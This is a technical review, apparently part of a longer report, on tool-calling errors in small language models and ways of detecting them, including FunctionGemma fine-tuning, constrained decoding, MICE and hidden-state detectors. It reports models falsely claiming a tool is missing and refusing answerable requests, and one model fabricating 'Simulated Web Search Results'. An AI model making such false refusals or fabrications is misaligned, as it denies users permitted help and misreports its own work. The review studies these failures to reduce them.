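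### Why switching on thinking can still help

Reasoning training changes a model's weights, but switching on thinking mode does not. Suppose a model calls useless tools on 20% of requests before reasoning training, and afterward on 50% with thinking off and 30% with thinking on. Training has made the model worse in both modes, but switching on thinking still lowers the error rate by 20 percentage points.

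This could happen if training makes a model more likely to act, while thinking lets it compare the request with the tool definition first. Thinking did reduce useless calls in the tests by Liu and colleagues and by Ke and colleagues, both of which counted only calls as errors.

Yin and colleagues' distractor results for Qwen3-8B go the other way, rising from 36.2% with thinking off to 56.8% with it on. This comparison involves no further training, so the distinction between training and thinking can't explain the conflict. The tests differ in their tools and scoring, and Yin and colleagues gave reasoning models a different prompt, with instructions to think and then call functions. A model that follows this prompt may use its reasoning to justify a call. When the reasoning-trained Qwen2.5-7B received the request about the car's route, it wrote in its reasoning that updating the sensor calibration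 "might help in choosing the best route".

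## FunctionGemma: a 270-million-parameter model for phones

FunctionGemma, which Google released in December 2025, is smaller than any of the models in the earlier sections. Google made it by training Gemma 3 270M, a general-purpose model, to call functions. The phone version takes up 288 megabytes, according to Unsloth's *functiongemma-270m-it*, a copy of Google's model card. *On-Device Function Calling in Google AI Edge Gallery* (Zheng, Ferev and Law, 2026) reports that the model processed prompts at 1,916 tokens per second on a Pixel 7 Pro. At that speed, a 1,000-token list of tools takes about half a second to process, compared with nearly two minutes for the compressed Hammer-7B on OPPO's phone.

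Google's model card describes FunctionGemma as a base for developers to fine-tune and advises against using it directly for dialogue. Google's *FunctionGemma* (2025), the release announcement, recommends the model for apps with a defined set of actions. It also suggests letting FunctionGemma handle common commands on the phone and pass harder ones to a larger model, such as Gemma 3 27B. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 58% to 85% on Mobile Actions, Google's own test of phone commands.

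Without fine-tuning, the model sometimes fails to call a relevant tool and sometimes calls a tool when none is relevant. Its BFCL relevance score is 61.1% (11 of 18 requests), about the same as the untuned Qwen3-0.6B's. Its irrelevance score is 73.7%, so it called a tool on about a quarter of the requests that no tool could serve. Outsiders can't easily check these scores. Filip_Fan asked how to reproduce them in *Inquiry regarding the evaluation setup for FunctionGemma on BFCL benchmark*, a post on Google's developer forum, and was told that BFCL needs a custom adapter to read the model's format and that no official one is public.

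### Two search tools with the same parameter

*A Guide to Fine-Tuning FunctionGemma* (Ji, 2026) uses an office assistant to show how fine-tuning can help a model choose between similar tools. The assistant has `search_knowledge_base` for internal company documents and `search_google` for public information. Both tools take a single text parameter called `query`, so the model can't tell from the parameters which one to use.

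Some requests fit both tools. Ji's example is "What are the best practices for writing a simple recursive function in Python?" The public web has plenty of answers, but the company may have its own coding standards. According to Google's technical guide to the same example, a generic model would search the web, while a business usually wants its own documents checked first. Hathidara and colleagues trained models to ask the user when several business tools fit, but here the choice depends on company policy, which the user may not know, so the developer has to teach it to the model.

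The data consist of 40 short requests, 20 for each tool, each paired with the correct call. Half are for training and half for testing. Google fine-tuned the model with SFT for eight passes over the 20 training examples. Ji warns developers to shuffle their data before splitting it, because if the file is sorted by tool, the model would be trained on one tool and tested on the other.

The guide prints every test reply, and they fall into these groups:

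| Response to the 20 test requests | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Called the right tool only | 2 | 16 |
| Called the wrong tool | 1 | 4 |
| Called both tools | 2 | 0 |
| Asked the user a question | 1 | 0 |
| Said it couldn't help | 14 | 0 |

In the printed replies, 14 of the original model's 18 failures are refusals and only three involve a choice between the tools, although Ji writes that the model chose the wrong tool or offered to discuss the policy. When the user asked how to access paystubs on the payroll portal, the model replied that it could only search internal company documents, but the question required that very search. When the user wanted to compare two phones, it said it couldn't look up external product information, even though `search_google` was in the list. Most of the gain from fine-tuning therefore came from getting the model to call a tool at all. The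 original model's main fault was the false missing-tool report, as it was in the first Qwen3-4B model that Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned.

The model also learned something about which search to choose. After training, it sent all ten internal questions to the internal search and six of the ten public ones to Google, a pattern that is unlikely to be chance. The four errors were all programming questions, such as how to undo a git commit. In the training data, general programming questions, such as one about the difference between two kinds of web interface, go to Google. The four searches would have been correct under a policy of checking internal documents first. Neither the post nor the guide shows what the trained model did with the question about recursive functions.

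With only 20 requests, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Replies were also scored only on the tool's name, so the trained model's reply to the paystub question counted as correct even though it searched for "paystubs API portal access codes". The user had written "ADP", the name of a payroll company, and hadn't asked for any codes.

### Fifteen phone actions

Fine-tuning for a fixed set of tools leaves open what happens when the set changes. Google's Mobile Actions data cover seven tools, which turn the flashlight on or off, create a contact, send an email, show a place on a map, open the Wi-Fi settings and create a calendar event. Google's *Fine-tune FunctionGemma 270M for Mobile Actions* shows developers how to train the model on them. (Google now also offers Mobile Actions on the Pixel 10 with a larger model, Gemma 4 E2B, according to Bonggolto (2026), in *Google's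 latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*.)

*Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (Rezagholizadeh and Samiee, 2026) introduces a second set with 15 tools. It adds tools for phone calls, text messages, photos, screenshots, battery and Bluetooth status, screen brightness and opening apps. Three of the 15 repeat actions from Google's set (flashlight on, flashlight off and email), so the two sets together cover 19 different actions.

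They generated the data in three steps:

1. A larger language model received the tool definitions and a worked example. It wrote about 300 requests for each tool and about 5,000 that combine several, such as checking the battery and taking a screenshot, along with the correct calls.
2. A program checked that every call named a listed function, included all the required arguments and gave each value the right type. It repaired or dropped the examples that failed.
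3. Another program added the tool list, the date and the time, to match Google's format. This left about 9,500 examples, of which 965 were for testing.

Nobody ran the calls, and the checks in the second step can catch an invented tool or a missing phone number, but not a number the larger model made up. If the larger model had responded to "Call Anna" with an invented but plausible number, the example would have passed and taught FunctionGemma to invent arguments.

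### The four versions on two tests

Rezagholizadeh and Samiee compared the untuned model, Google's version for the seven original tools, a version they fine-tuned on the new data alone, and one they fine-tuned on both sets. They used full supervised fine-tuning instead of LoRA because the model is small enough to train on a single accelerator. The second test has 961 requests from Google's data. A request counts as correct under "function" or "arguments" only if that part of every call matches exactly, and under "both" only if the two parts do.

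| Version | New tools: function | Arguments | Both | Google's tools: function | Arguments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 48.8% | 40.2% | 29.3% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 58.8% |
| Google's | 35.0% | 33.1% | 17.2% | 99.8% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| New data only | 100.0% | 76.5% | 76.5% | 86.4% | 62.5% | 60.2% |
| Both sets | 96.0% | 76.5% | 76.5% | 95.3% | 82.3% | 82.3% |

Training on the seven original tools made the model worse at the new ones than it had been without any fine-tuning. The new tools were in the prompt, so the model could have called them. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee suggest that it called familiar functions such as `open_wifi_settings` instead, but they don't show any of its replies. Since `open_wifi_settings` isn't one of the 15 listed tools, a call to it would be an invented tool call.

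The scores partly support their explanation. On about 16% of the new requests, Google's version got the arguments right but the function wrong. Ten of the 15 new functions take no arguments, so a call to `open_wifi_settings` instead of `take_screenshot` would still have the right arguments. A reply without a call should not be scored this way, unless the scoring program treats a missing call as an empty set of arguments. The other failures could include refusals as well as wrong calls.

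The flashlight gives a clearer view of the problem, because the action is the same in both sets and only the name differs. These are the scores for requests that begin with a flashlight command:

| Function | Untuned | Google's | New data only | Both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `turn_on_flashlight` (Google's set) | 69.4% | 95.3% | 48.2% | 90.6% |
| `turnOn_light` (new set) | 31.5% | 6.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
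| `turn_off_flashlight` (Google's set) | 80.2% | 97.8% | 70.3% | 94.5% |
| `turnOff_light` (new set) | 100.0% | 28.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Each specialist improved or stayed perfect with the names used in its training, and got worse with the other names. This looks like the reliance on memorised names that Lin and colleagues tried to prevent by masking names in Hammer's training data. Neither specialist's published recipe mentions masking. But names can't be the whole explanation, because both sets call the email function `send_email`, and Google's version still failed on all 29 of the new requests that begin with an email, even when missing optional values weren't counted as errors. A developer who renames a tool after fine-tuning should test the model again, even if the tool still does the same job.

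### A missing true-or-false value

The version trained on the new data chose the right functions on all 965 requests but scored only 76.5% overall, mainly because it omitted two true-or-false values. One, `dial_call`, determines whether the phone places a call directly or opens the dial pad, and the other concerns how the phone sends an email. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee rescored the results, assuming that the phone fills in "false" for both and allowing the model to add or omit any other optional value. The version trained on the new data rose to 100%, and the one trained on both sets rose to 96.0%. Google's version stayed at 17.2%, so differences in optional values did not explain its errors.

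It's odd that a model would learn everything else perfectly but never learn to write values that appear in its training labels. The version trained on both sets also had exactly the same strict score in all 15 categories. A fault in how the software writes or reads true-or-false values could explain both results, and developers should rule that out before training the model further.

The rescoring may also be too lenient. In the paper's example of a phone command, the missing value defaults to "false" and the phone places the call. If the correct value had been "true", the phone would presumably have placed the call instead of opening the dial pad, yet the rescoring would still count the reply as correct. The text of an SMS is also optional in this tool list, so a blank message would count as correct too.

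The test also partly explains the 100% score. The same larger model wrote the training and test requests, and with about 300 ways of asking for a screenshot, many test requests are probably close to ones the small model trained on. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee acknowledge that real users will phrase requests less predictably.

### How much of the original ability was lost

On Google's tools, the version trained on both sets scored 82.3%, eight points below Google's specialist. It scored lower on all seven tools, with the largest drop on map searches (from 74.3% to 62.8%) and the smallest on turning the flashlight off (from 97.8% to 94.5%). Rezagholizadeh and Samiee consider this drop acceptable because the model covers more than twice as many tools. Including the original data mattered, because the version trained only on the new data scored 60.2%, about the same as the untuned model.

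The new tools may not have caused the whole loss. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee didn't train a version on Google's data alone with their own settings, so some of the eight points could come from differences between their training and Google's. They also measured 90.3% for Google's own fine-tuned model, while Google published 85%, so a few points can depend on the setup.

The loss on the new tools was smaller. The version trained on both sets got the sequence of functions wrong on 39 of the 965 new requests, while the version trained only on the new data made no such errors. Of these 39 requests, 33 begin with a text message. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee report that the model sometimes merged or swapped the two calls when a user wanted to text someone and then phone them.

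### Requests that no added tool will cover

Adding a tool lets the model serve a request that it previously couldn't, but other requests remain unsupported, and some may now be easy to mistake for ones the new tool can handle. For example, once the phone has `bluetooth_status`, a user might ask it to turn Bluetooth off. The model should decline, because the tool can only report whether Bluetooth is on. A developer could add another tool to turn it off, but users would still ask for things no tool covers, such as a taxi or a change to a train ticket.

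Rezagholizadeh and Samiee's dataset pairs every request with a call, as do the 40 examples in Google's tool-selection guide. To learn to decline, a model needs examples of declining, and neither dataset has any. Training on such data could well make FunctionGemma call useless tools more often, as it did with Kovalenko and Redchych's Qwen3-4B, but Google reports an irrelevance score only for the untuned model.

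Declining matters even more if FunctionGemma passes harder requests to a larger model, as Google suggests. If the small model decides which requests to pass on, it has to recognise when one is outside its own set of actions. If it made a useless tool call instead, the larger model would never receive the request.

Missing details are likely to be just as common. The `phone_call` function requires a number, and none of the 19 actions looks up a contact, so if a user says "Call Anna", the model should ask for her number. According to the model card, FunctionGemma's original training data included replies that ask for clarification, but fine-tuning on calls alone may make the model less likely to ask. In Google's search example, the model asked one unnecessary question about what to search for before fine-tuning, and none afterward.

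Neither Google's search example nor the 15-tool study tests requests with no suitable tool or with missing details. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee leave incomplete and ambiguous requests to future work. Their results show that a model of this size can learn to call new tools, but not whether it can learn when to decline or ask for details. They could find out by removing the correct tool from some of their 965 test requests and a required detail from others, then retesting all four versions.

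## Checking a call before it is executed

A small model will write some bad calls however a developer trains it. The surrounding program can check every call before running it and block those that fail the check.

Suppose that the weather assistant has only `get_weather`, which requires a city and a date. The user asks "Will it rain on 12 March?" and the model writes:

```
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "London", "date": "12 March"}}
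```

The program can check four things in turn:

1. Is the function in the list? It is, so the call passes.
2. Do the arguments have the required names and types? The definition asks for two strings called `city` and `date`, and the call has both.
3. Did each value come from the user or an earlier tool result? The user gave the date, but nobody mentioned London, so the call fails.
4. Does the tool serve the request? The user wants a forecast, so this check alone would have let the call through.

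The invented city passes the first two checks because a tool definition describes the form of a value, not where the value comes from. Even if a developer replaced "string" with a list of real cities, London would still pass because it would be on the list.

Other errors fail at other points:

| Request | Call | First check that fails |
|---|---|---|
| "Book me a train to Oslo on 12 March." | `book_train` with Oslo and 12 March | Function in the list |
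| "What will the weather be in Oslo on 12 March?" | `get_weather` with Oslo as `town` | Names and types |
| "Will it rain on 12 March?" | `get_weather` with London and 12 March | Source of each value |
| "Book me a train to Oslo on 12 March." | `get_weather` with Oslo and 12 March | Purpose of the tool |

Every SABEval case resembles the last row, so the first three checks would miss all of that test's errors.

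### How far the simple checks go

A few lines of ordinary code can do the first two checks. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors of 18 models on 750 BFCL requests, all of which needed a call. The last column below, calculated from the paper's figures, shows the share of each model's errors that a parser and the first two checks could catch.

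| Model | Correct | Invented function or parameter name | Unreadable, incomplete or wrong type | Wrong value | Needless call | Errors the simple checks could catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 13.7% | 6.3% | 76.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 95% |
| Phi-4-mini | 80.1% | 0.5% | 13.9% | 5.1% | 0.4% | 72% |
| xLAM-2-8B | 87.2% | 0.3% | 6.7% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 0.4% | 4.4% | 5.5% | 0.9% | 43% |

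These checks help better models less, because wrong values in well-formed calls make up a larger share of their errors. That share is about 4% for Gemma 3 1B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. The table understates the need for the other two checks, because every request had a suitable tool and the models had little reason to call an unsuitable one.

### Tracing a value to its source

The source check is harder to write because a correct value may not appear in the conversation word for word. For example, if the user says "tomorrow", the call needs a date. *CAST* (2026), a method for training tool-calling agents, instructs its language-model judge to accept only values that appear verbatim in the permitted sources, which rules out typical defaults and "obvious" values. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, instructs its judge to also accept format conversions, simple arithmetic and standard defaults.

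The strict rule would stop a call for London, but it would also stop one with a correctly converted date. The looser rule avoids that false alarm but needs a judge that can tell a conversion from a guess. Neither rule guarantees that the model used the right value. If the user writes "I'm leaving London for Oslo on 12 March. Will it rain there?", a call for London passes a word-for-word search.

EVA-Bench also rates an invented value worse when the tool changes something, even if the call succeeds. A developer could likewise check forecast calls loosely and payment calls strictly.

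The purpose check needs a judge too, such as the GPT-4o relevance judge that Xu and colleagues used for Relign. To run this check, a phone assistant would have to send the request to a server or use the small model to judge its own call.

### Constrained decoding

Instead of rejecting an invalid call afterwards, the program can prevent the model from writing one. In constrained decoding, software works out which tokens could continue a valid output and sets the probability of all others to zero. It then rescales the rest:

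p′(token) = p(token) / (total probability of the permitted tokens)

If decoding is constrained to the tool schema, the weather assistant can only write `get_weather` after `{"name": "`, so it can't produce `book_train`. The same constraint can enforce parameter names and types. However, it can't check whether the user mentioned London, because the schema accepts any text as a city.

If the software permits only tool calls, the model can't decline a request that no tool fits. Suppose the user asks for a train ticket and the only tool reports the weather. The model assigns a 90% probability to "I", the start of "I can't book trains", and 2% to the bracket that opens a call. Since the software allows only the bracket, its probability rises to 100%, and the model has to call the weather tool.

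Current interfaces have a setting that forces the model to call a tool. According to Red Hat's *Tool choice options reference*, which documents a server for running models, a model in "required" mode "cannot respond without making a tool call" and might call an inappropriate tool if no suitable one exists. AWS's *ToolChoice* (2026) describes an equivalent setting in Amazon's Bedrock service, called "any", under which the model generates no text. According to vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the manual for a widely used program that runs models, naming the function to call guarantees "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one". The "auto" setting lets the model reply in words.

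A developer can also add "None" to the permitted names, but small models may then choose it too rarely. When Lee and colleagues, who renamed tools to suit each model, tried this, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of correct declines fell from 83.6% to 60.9%. Janghoon Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested the effect on 200 pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair had the same wording and came with ten tools, but only one list included a suitable tool. These are the results in English:

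| Model | Correct declines: free | Constrained | Right tool: free | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.0% | 35.5% | 26.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 77.0% | 50.5% | 33.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.0% | 48.2% | 12.9% | 72.5% |

All three models chose the right tool more often under the constraint but declined unsupported requests less often. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the constraint helps the 0.6B model as long as fewer than about 37% of requests are unsupported.

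Stopping the 4B model's reply after the first line raised its score from 12.9% to 66.6%, so the list of names explains little of its gain. The model's longer explanations probably lowered its score because Janghoon Lee counted a reply as wrong if it named more than one tool.

When the requests were translated into Korean, only the 1.7B model lost a clear number of correct declines. Across both languages, constraining replies with the list of names turned 698 wrong replies into correct declines, compared with only stopping replies after one line. In 545 of these cases, the reply without the list had contained no readable answer. The constraint was therefore useful mostly for repairing garbled output rather than for improving the models' judgement.

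### Estimating confidence from the model's layers

A program can also look for signs of uncertainty in the model. The simplest is the probability the model assigned to its call, but small models often assign high probabilities to wrong calls. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) added information from inside the model.

MICE estimates the chance that a tool call is correct, partly by using the model's earlier layers. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one determines the output. MICE also converts the state of each earlier layer into text, to see what the model would have written had it stopped there. A second language model measures how closely each of these texts resembles the final call, and a classifier combines the similarity scores with the call's probability to produce the estimate. A call that emerges only in the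 last few layers may deserve less trust than one that took shape gradually.

The program runs the call only if the estimated chance exceeds a threshold:

threshold = c / (1 + c)

Here c is the harm of a wrong call divided by the benefit of a correct one. The threshold is 90% if the harm is nine times the benefit, and 50% if they are equal.

Subramani and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,500 labelled calls and tested it on 750. Each correct call that the program ran earned 1 point, each wrong one lost c points, and each blocked call scored 0. The table shows average points per request. "Recalibrated" means that the model's own probability was adjusted to match how often its calls had been correct.

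| Model | c = 1: own probability | Recalibrated | MICE | c = 9: own probability | Recalibrated | MICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.100 | −0.323 | 0.000 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.129 | 0.017 | 0.072 | −0.579 | 0.000 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.209 | 0.000 | 0.071 | −1.528 | 0.000 | 0.013 |

In five of the six cases, trusting the model's own probability scored worse than never calling a tool. MICE always scored slightly above zero. The scores at low risk suggest that only about 30% to 42% of the models' calls were correct, so a perfect check would score 0.30 to 0.42 points at every level of risk. When a wrong call did little harm, MICE scored almost the same as running every call.

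MICE did no better than recalibration on tools absent from its training data. Every request in the dataset needed a call, so the experiment doesn't show whether MICE would stop an unnecessary one. Running a second language model on every layer's draft is also a lot of extra computation for a phone.

### Detecting wrong calls from hidden states

Newer detectors use the model's internal activations, or hidden states. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained a small classifier on the last layer's states at the function name, the arguments and the end of the call. The classifier does not require running the model a second time. The last column below shows the accuracy of a detector that approves every call.

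| Model | Wrong calls caught | Correct calls flagged | Accuracy | Accuracy if it flagged nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 62% | 24% | 74% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 18% | 73% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53% | 3% | 86% | 76% |

On Qwen 7B, only 34% of the flagged calls were wrong. For two of the models, the table covers all 2,411 calls, although the plan was to reserve only a fifth for testing. The detector may therefore have been trained on many of the calls it was tested on, so its true results may be worse than the table shows.

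Healy and colleagues compared their detector with running the model three times and flagging calls that differ. Repetition caught 73% of wrong calls for Llama and 79% for GPT-OSS, more than the detector did for either model, and almost never flagged a correct call. For Qwen, it caught 45%, fewer than the detector. The paper concludes that the detector catches more errors, but the figures it compares average the detector's performance over correct and wrong calls. A developer who can run the model three times per call should probably try repetition first.

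Yeats and colleagues used a simpler detector, a linear classifier on the model's internal state at the end of the call. They left out models that got 20% or more of their calls wrong, which excluded every model below seven billion parameters. In most of the others, a wrong call scored higher than a correct one more than 80% of the time, and the detector worked best on the middle and later layers. But when set to catch 90% of wrong calls, it also flagged 50% to 60% of correct ones in models of about eight billion parameters and about 34% in 70-billion-parameter models.

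For a model like Qwen3-8B, which got about 11% of its calls wrong, that would mean about 590 alarms per 1,000 calls, about 100 of them justified. An assistant that asked the user to confirm every flagged forecast request would be too annoying to use. The same detector could be useful for bank transfers, where many apps ask for confirmation anyway.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tried to predict errors before the model writes anything. For each tool, they averaged the model's hidden states over a few example requests, and they treated a new request as risky if it was about equally close to two of these averages. The check takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. On Gemma 3 4B, a request that led to a wrong call was rated riskier than one that led to a correct call about 75% of the time. But the model made only 19 errors,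 and most of the signal came from a quirk of the test, in which nearly all errors fell on tool lists where at least two tools had example requests. Within those lists, the same measure was 51% to 63% across the three models tested, where 50% is chance.

### Perceived need and true need

All of these detectors ask whether a call is correct. In the framework paper *To Call or Not to Call*, which shares its title with Shi and colleagues' study of When2Call, Wu, Lee and colleagues ask whether the model needed a tool in the first place. They ran seven models with a web search and a calculator, and compared four things:

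- True need: without the tool, the model's answer falls below an acceptable standard.
- Perceived need: the model says that it needs help, when asked without any mention of a tool.
- True utility: the score with the tool minus the score without it.
- Perceived utility: the model chooses to call the tool.

GPT-OSS 120B needed help with 350 of 500 requests to describe people, places and other entities, and searching improved 44% of those answers. On the other 150, searching made 32% of the answers worse. Llama 3.2 3B, the only small model in the study, searched every time, whether or not it said it needed help. It scored 0.70, but would have scored 0.83 with 57% as many searches if it had searched only when doing so improved the answer.

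Wu, Lee and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict true need from the model's hidden state before it answers without a tool. For most models, it predicted need better than the model's own statement did. These are the scores for Llama 3.2 3B when the model chose its own calls and when the estimator chose them:

| Limit on calls | Search: model | Estimator | Hard arithmetic: model | Estimator |
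|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 80% of requests | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 40% of requests | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 20% of requests | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The estimator helped whenever calls were limited, but it was compared with a weak baseline, which kept the model's first calls until the limit was reached, so the model could not choose the most useful ones. On arithmetic, the score rose as the number of calls fell, because Llama often failed to use the calculator properly. Mistral 3.1 24B also lost eight points on these problems when the estimator made it call the calculator more often.

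Utility was much harder to predict, and the classifiers for it gave only small, inconsistent gains. This matters because an estimator of need alone would favour calling a tool even if it is unsuitable. For example, a model can't know whether a PlayStation game is on sale today, so it needs a tool, but a Nintendo tool won't help.

### Checking replies that contain no call

Pötzsch and colleagues recorded no call when Granite-4.0-350M returned a reply saying it had no weather data, so the four checks had nothing to inspect. Healy and colleagues count skipping a needed tool as an error, but their detector reads the function name and arguments, which such a reply doesn't have.

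Output restrictions can also prevent tool calls. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) found that several models stopped calling tools when a developer also required the reply to follow a fixed data format. The format excluded the character that opens a call in Qwen models, so they couldn't write one. One model filled a field with "Simulated Web Search Results" instead. These models had at least 20 billion parameters, but the same restriction would block a small model that opens calls with that character. The remedy was to impose the format only on the final answer, after the model had finished its tool calls.

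To catch a false missing-tool report, a program would have to examine every reply without a call. It would have to determine from the user's request, the conversation and the full tool list whether any listed tool could serve the request, which means applying the purpose check to every tool instead of one. It would also have to check whether the required values were available, since "Which city?" is a correct reply to the rain question.

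Searching for phrases such as "I don't have access" can find possible false reports of missing tools, but it can't show whether they are false. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem with replies given after a tool had returned unusable data. They gave their judge the tool's definition so that it could treat "I can't access account balances" as false if the tool looked up balances. In a small sample, the judge agreed with a human on 94% of the replies that this rule covered.

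Their remedy may also apply to tool calling. They added a sentence requiring the model to write a status, OK or FAILED, before its answer, and misleading replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. A tool-calling assistant could likewise be required to label each reply without a call as "no suitable tool", "missing detail" or "direct answer". The program would then send only replies labelled "no suitable tool" to the judge, though a small model may choose the wrong label. If the judge found a suitable tool, the program could name it and ask the model to try again, but Zhao and colleagues' retries show that a badly timed second attempt can spoil a correct result.
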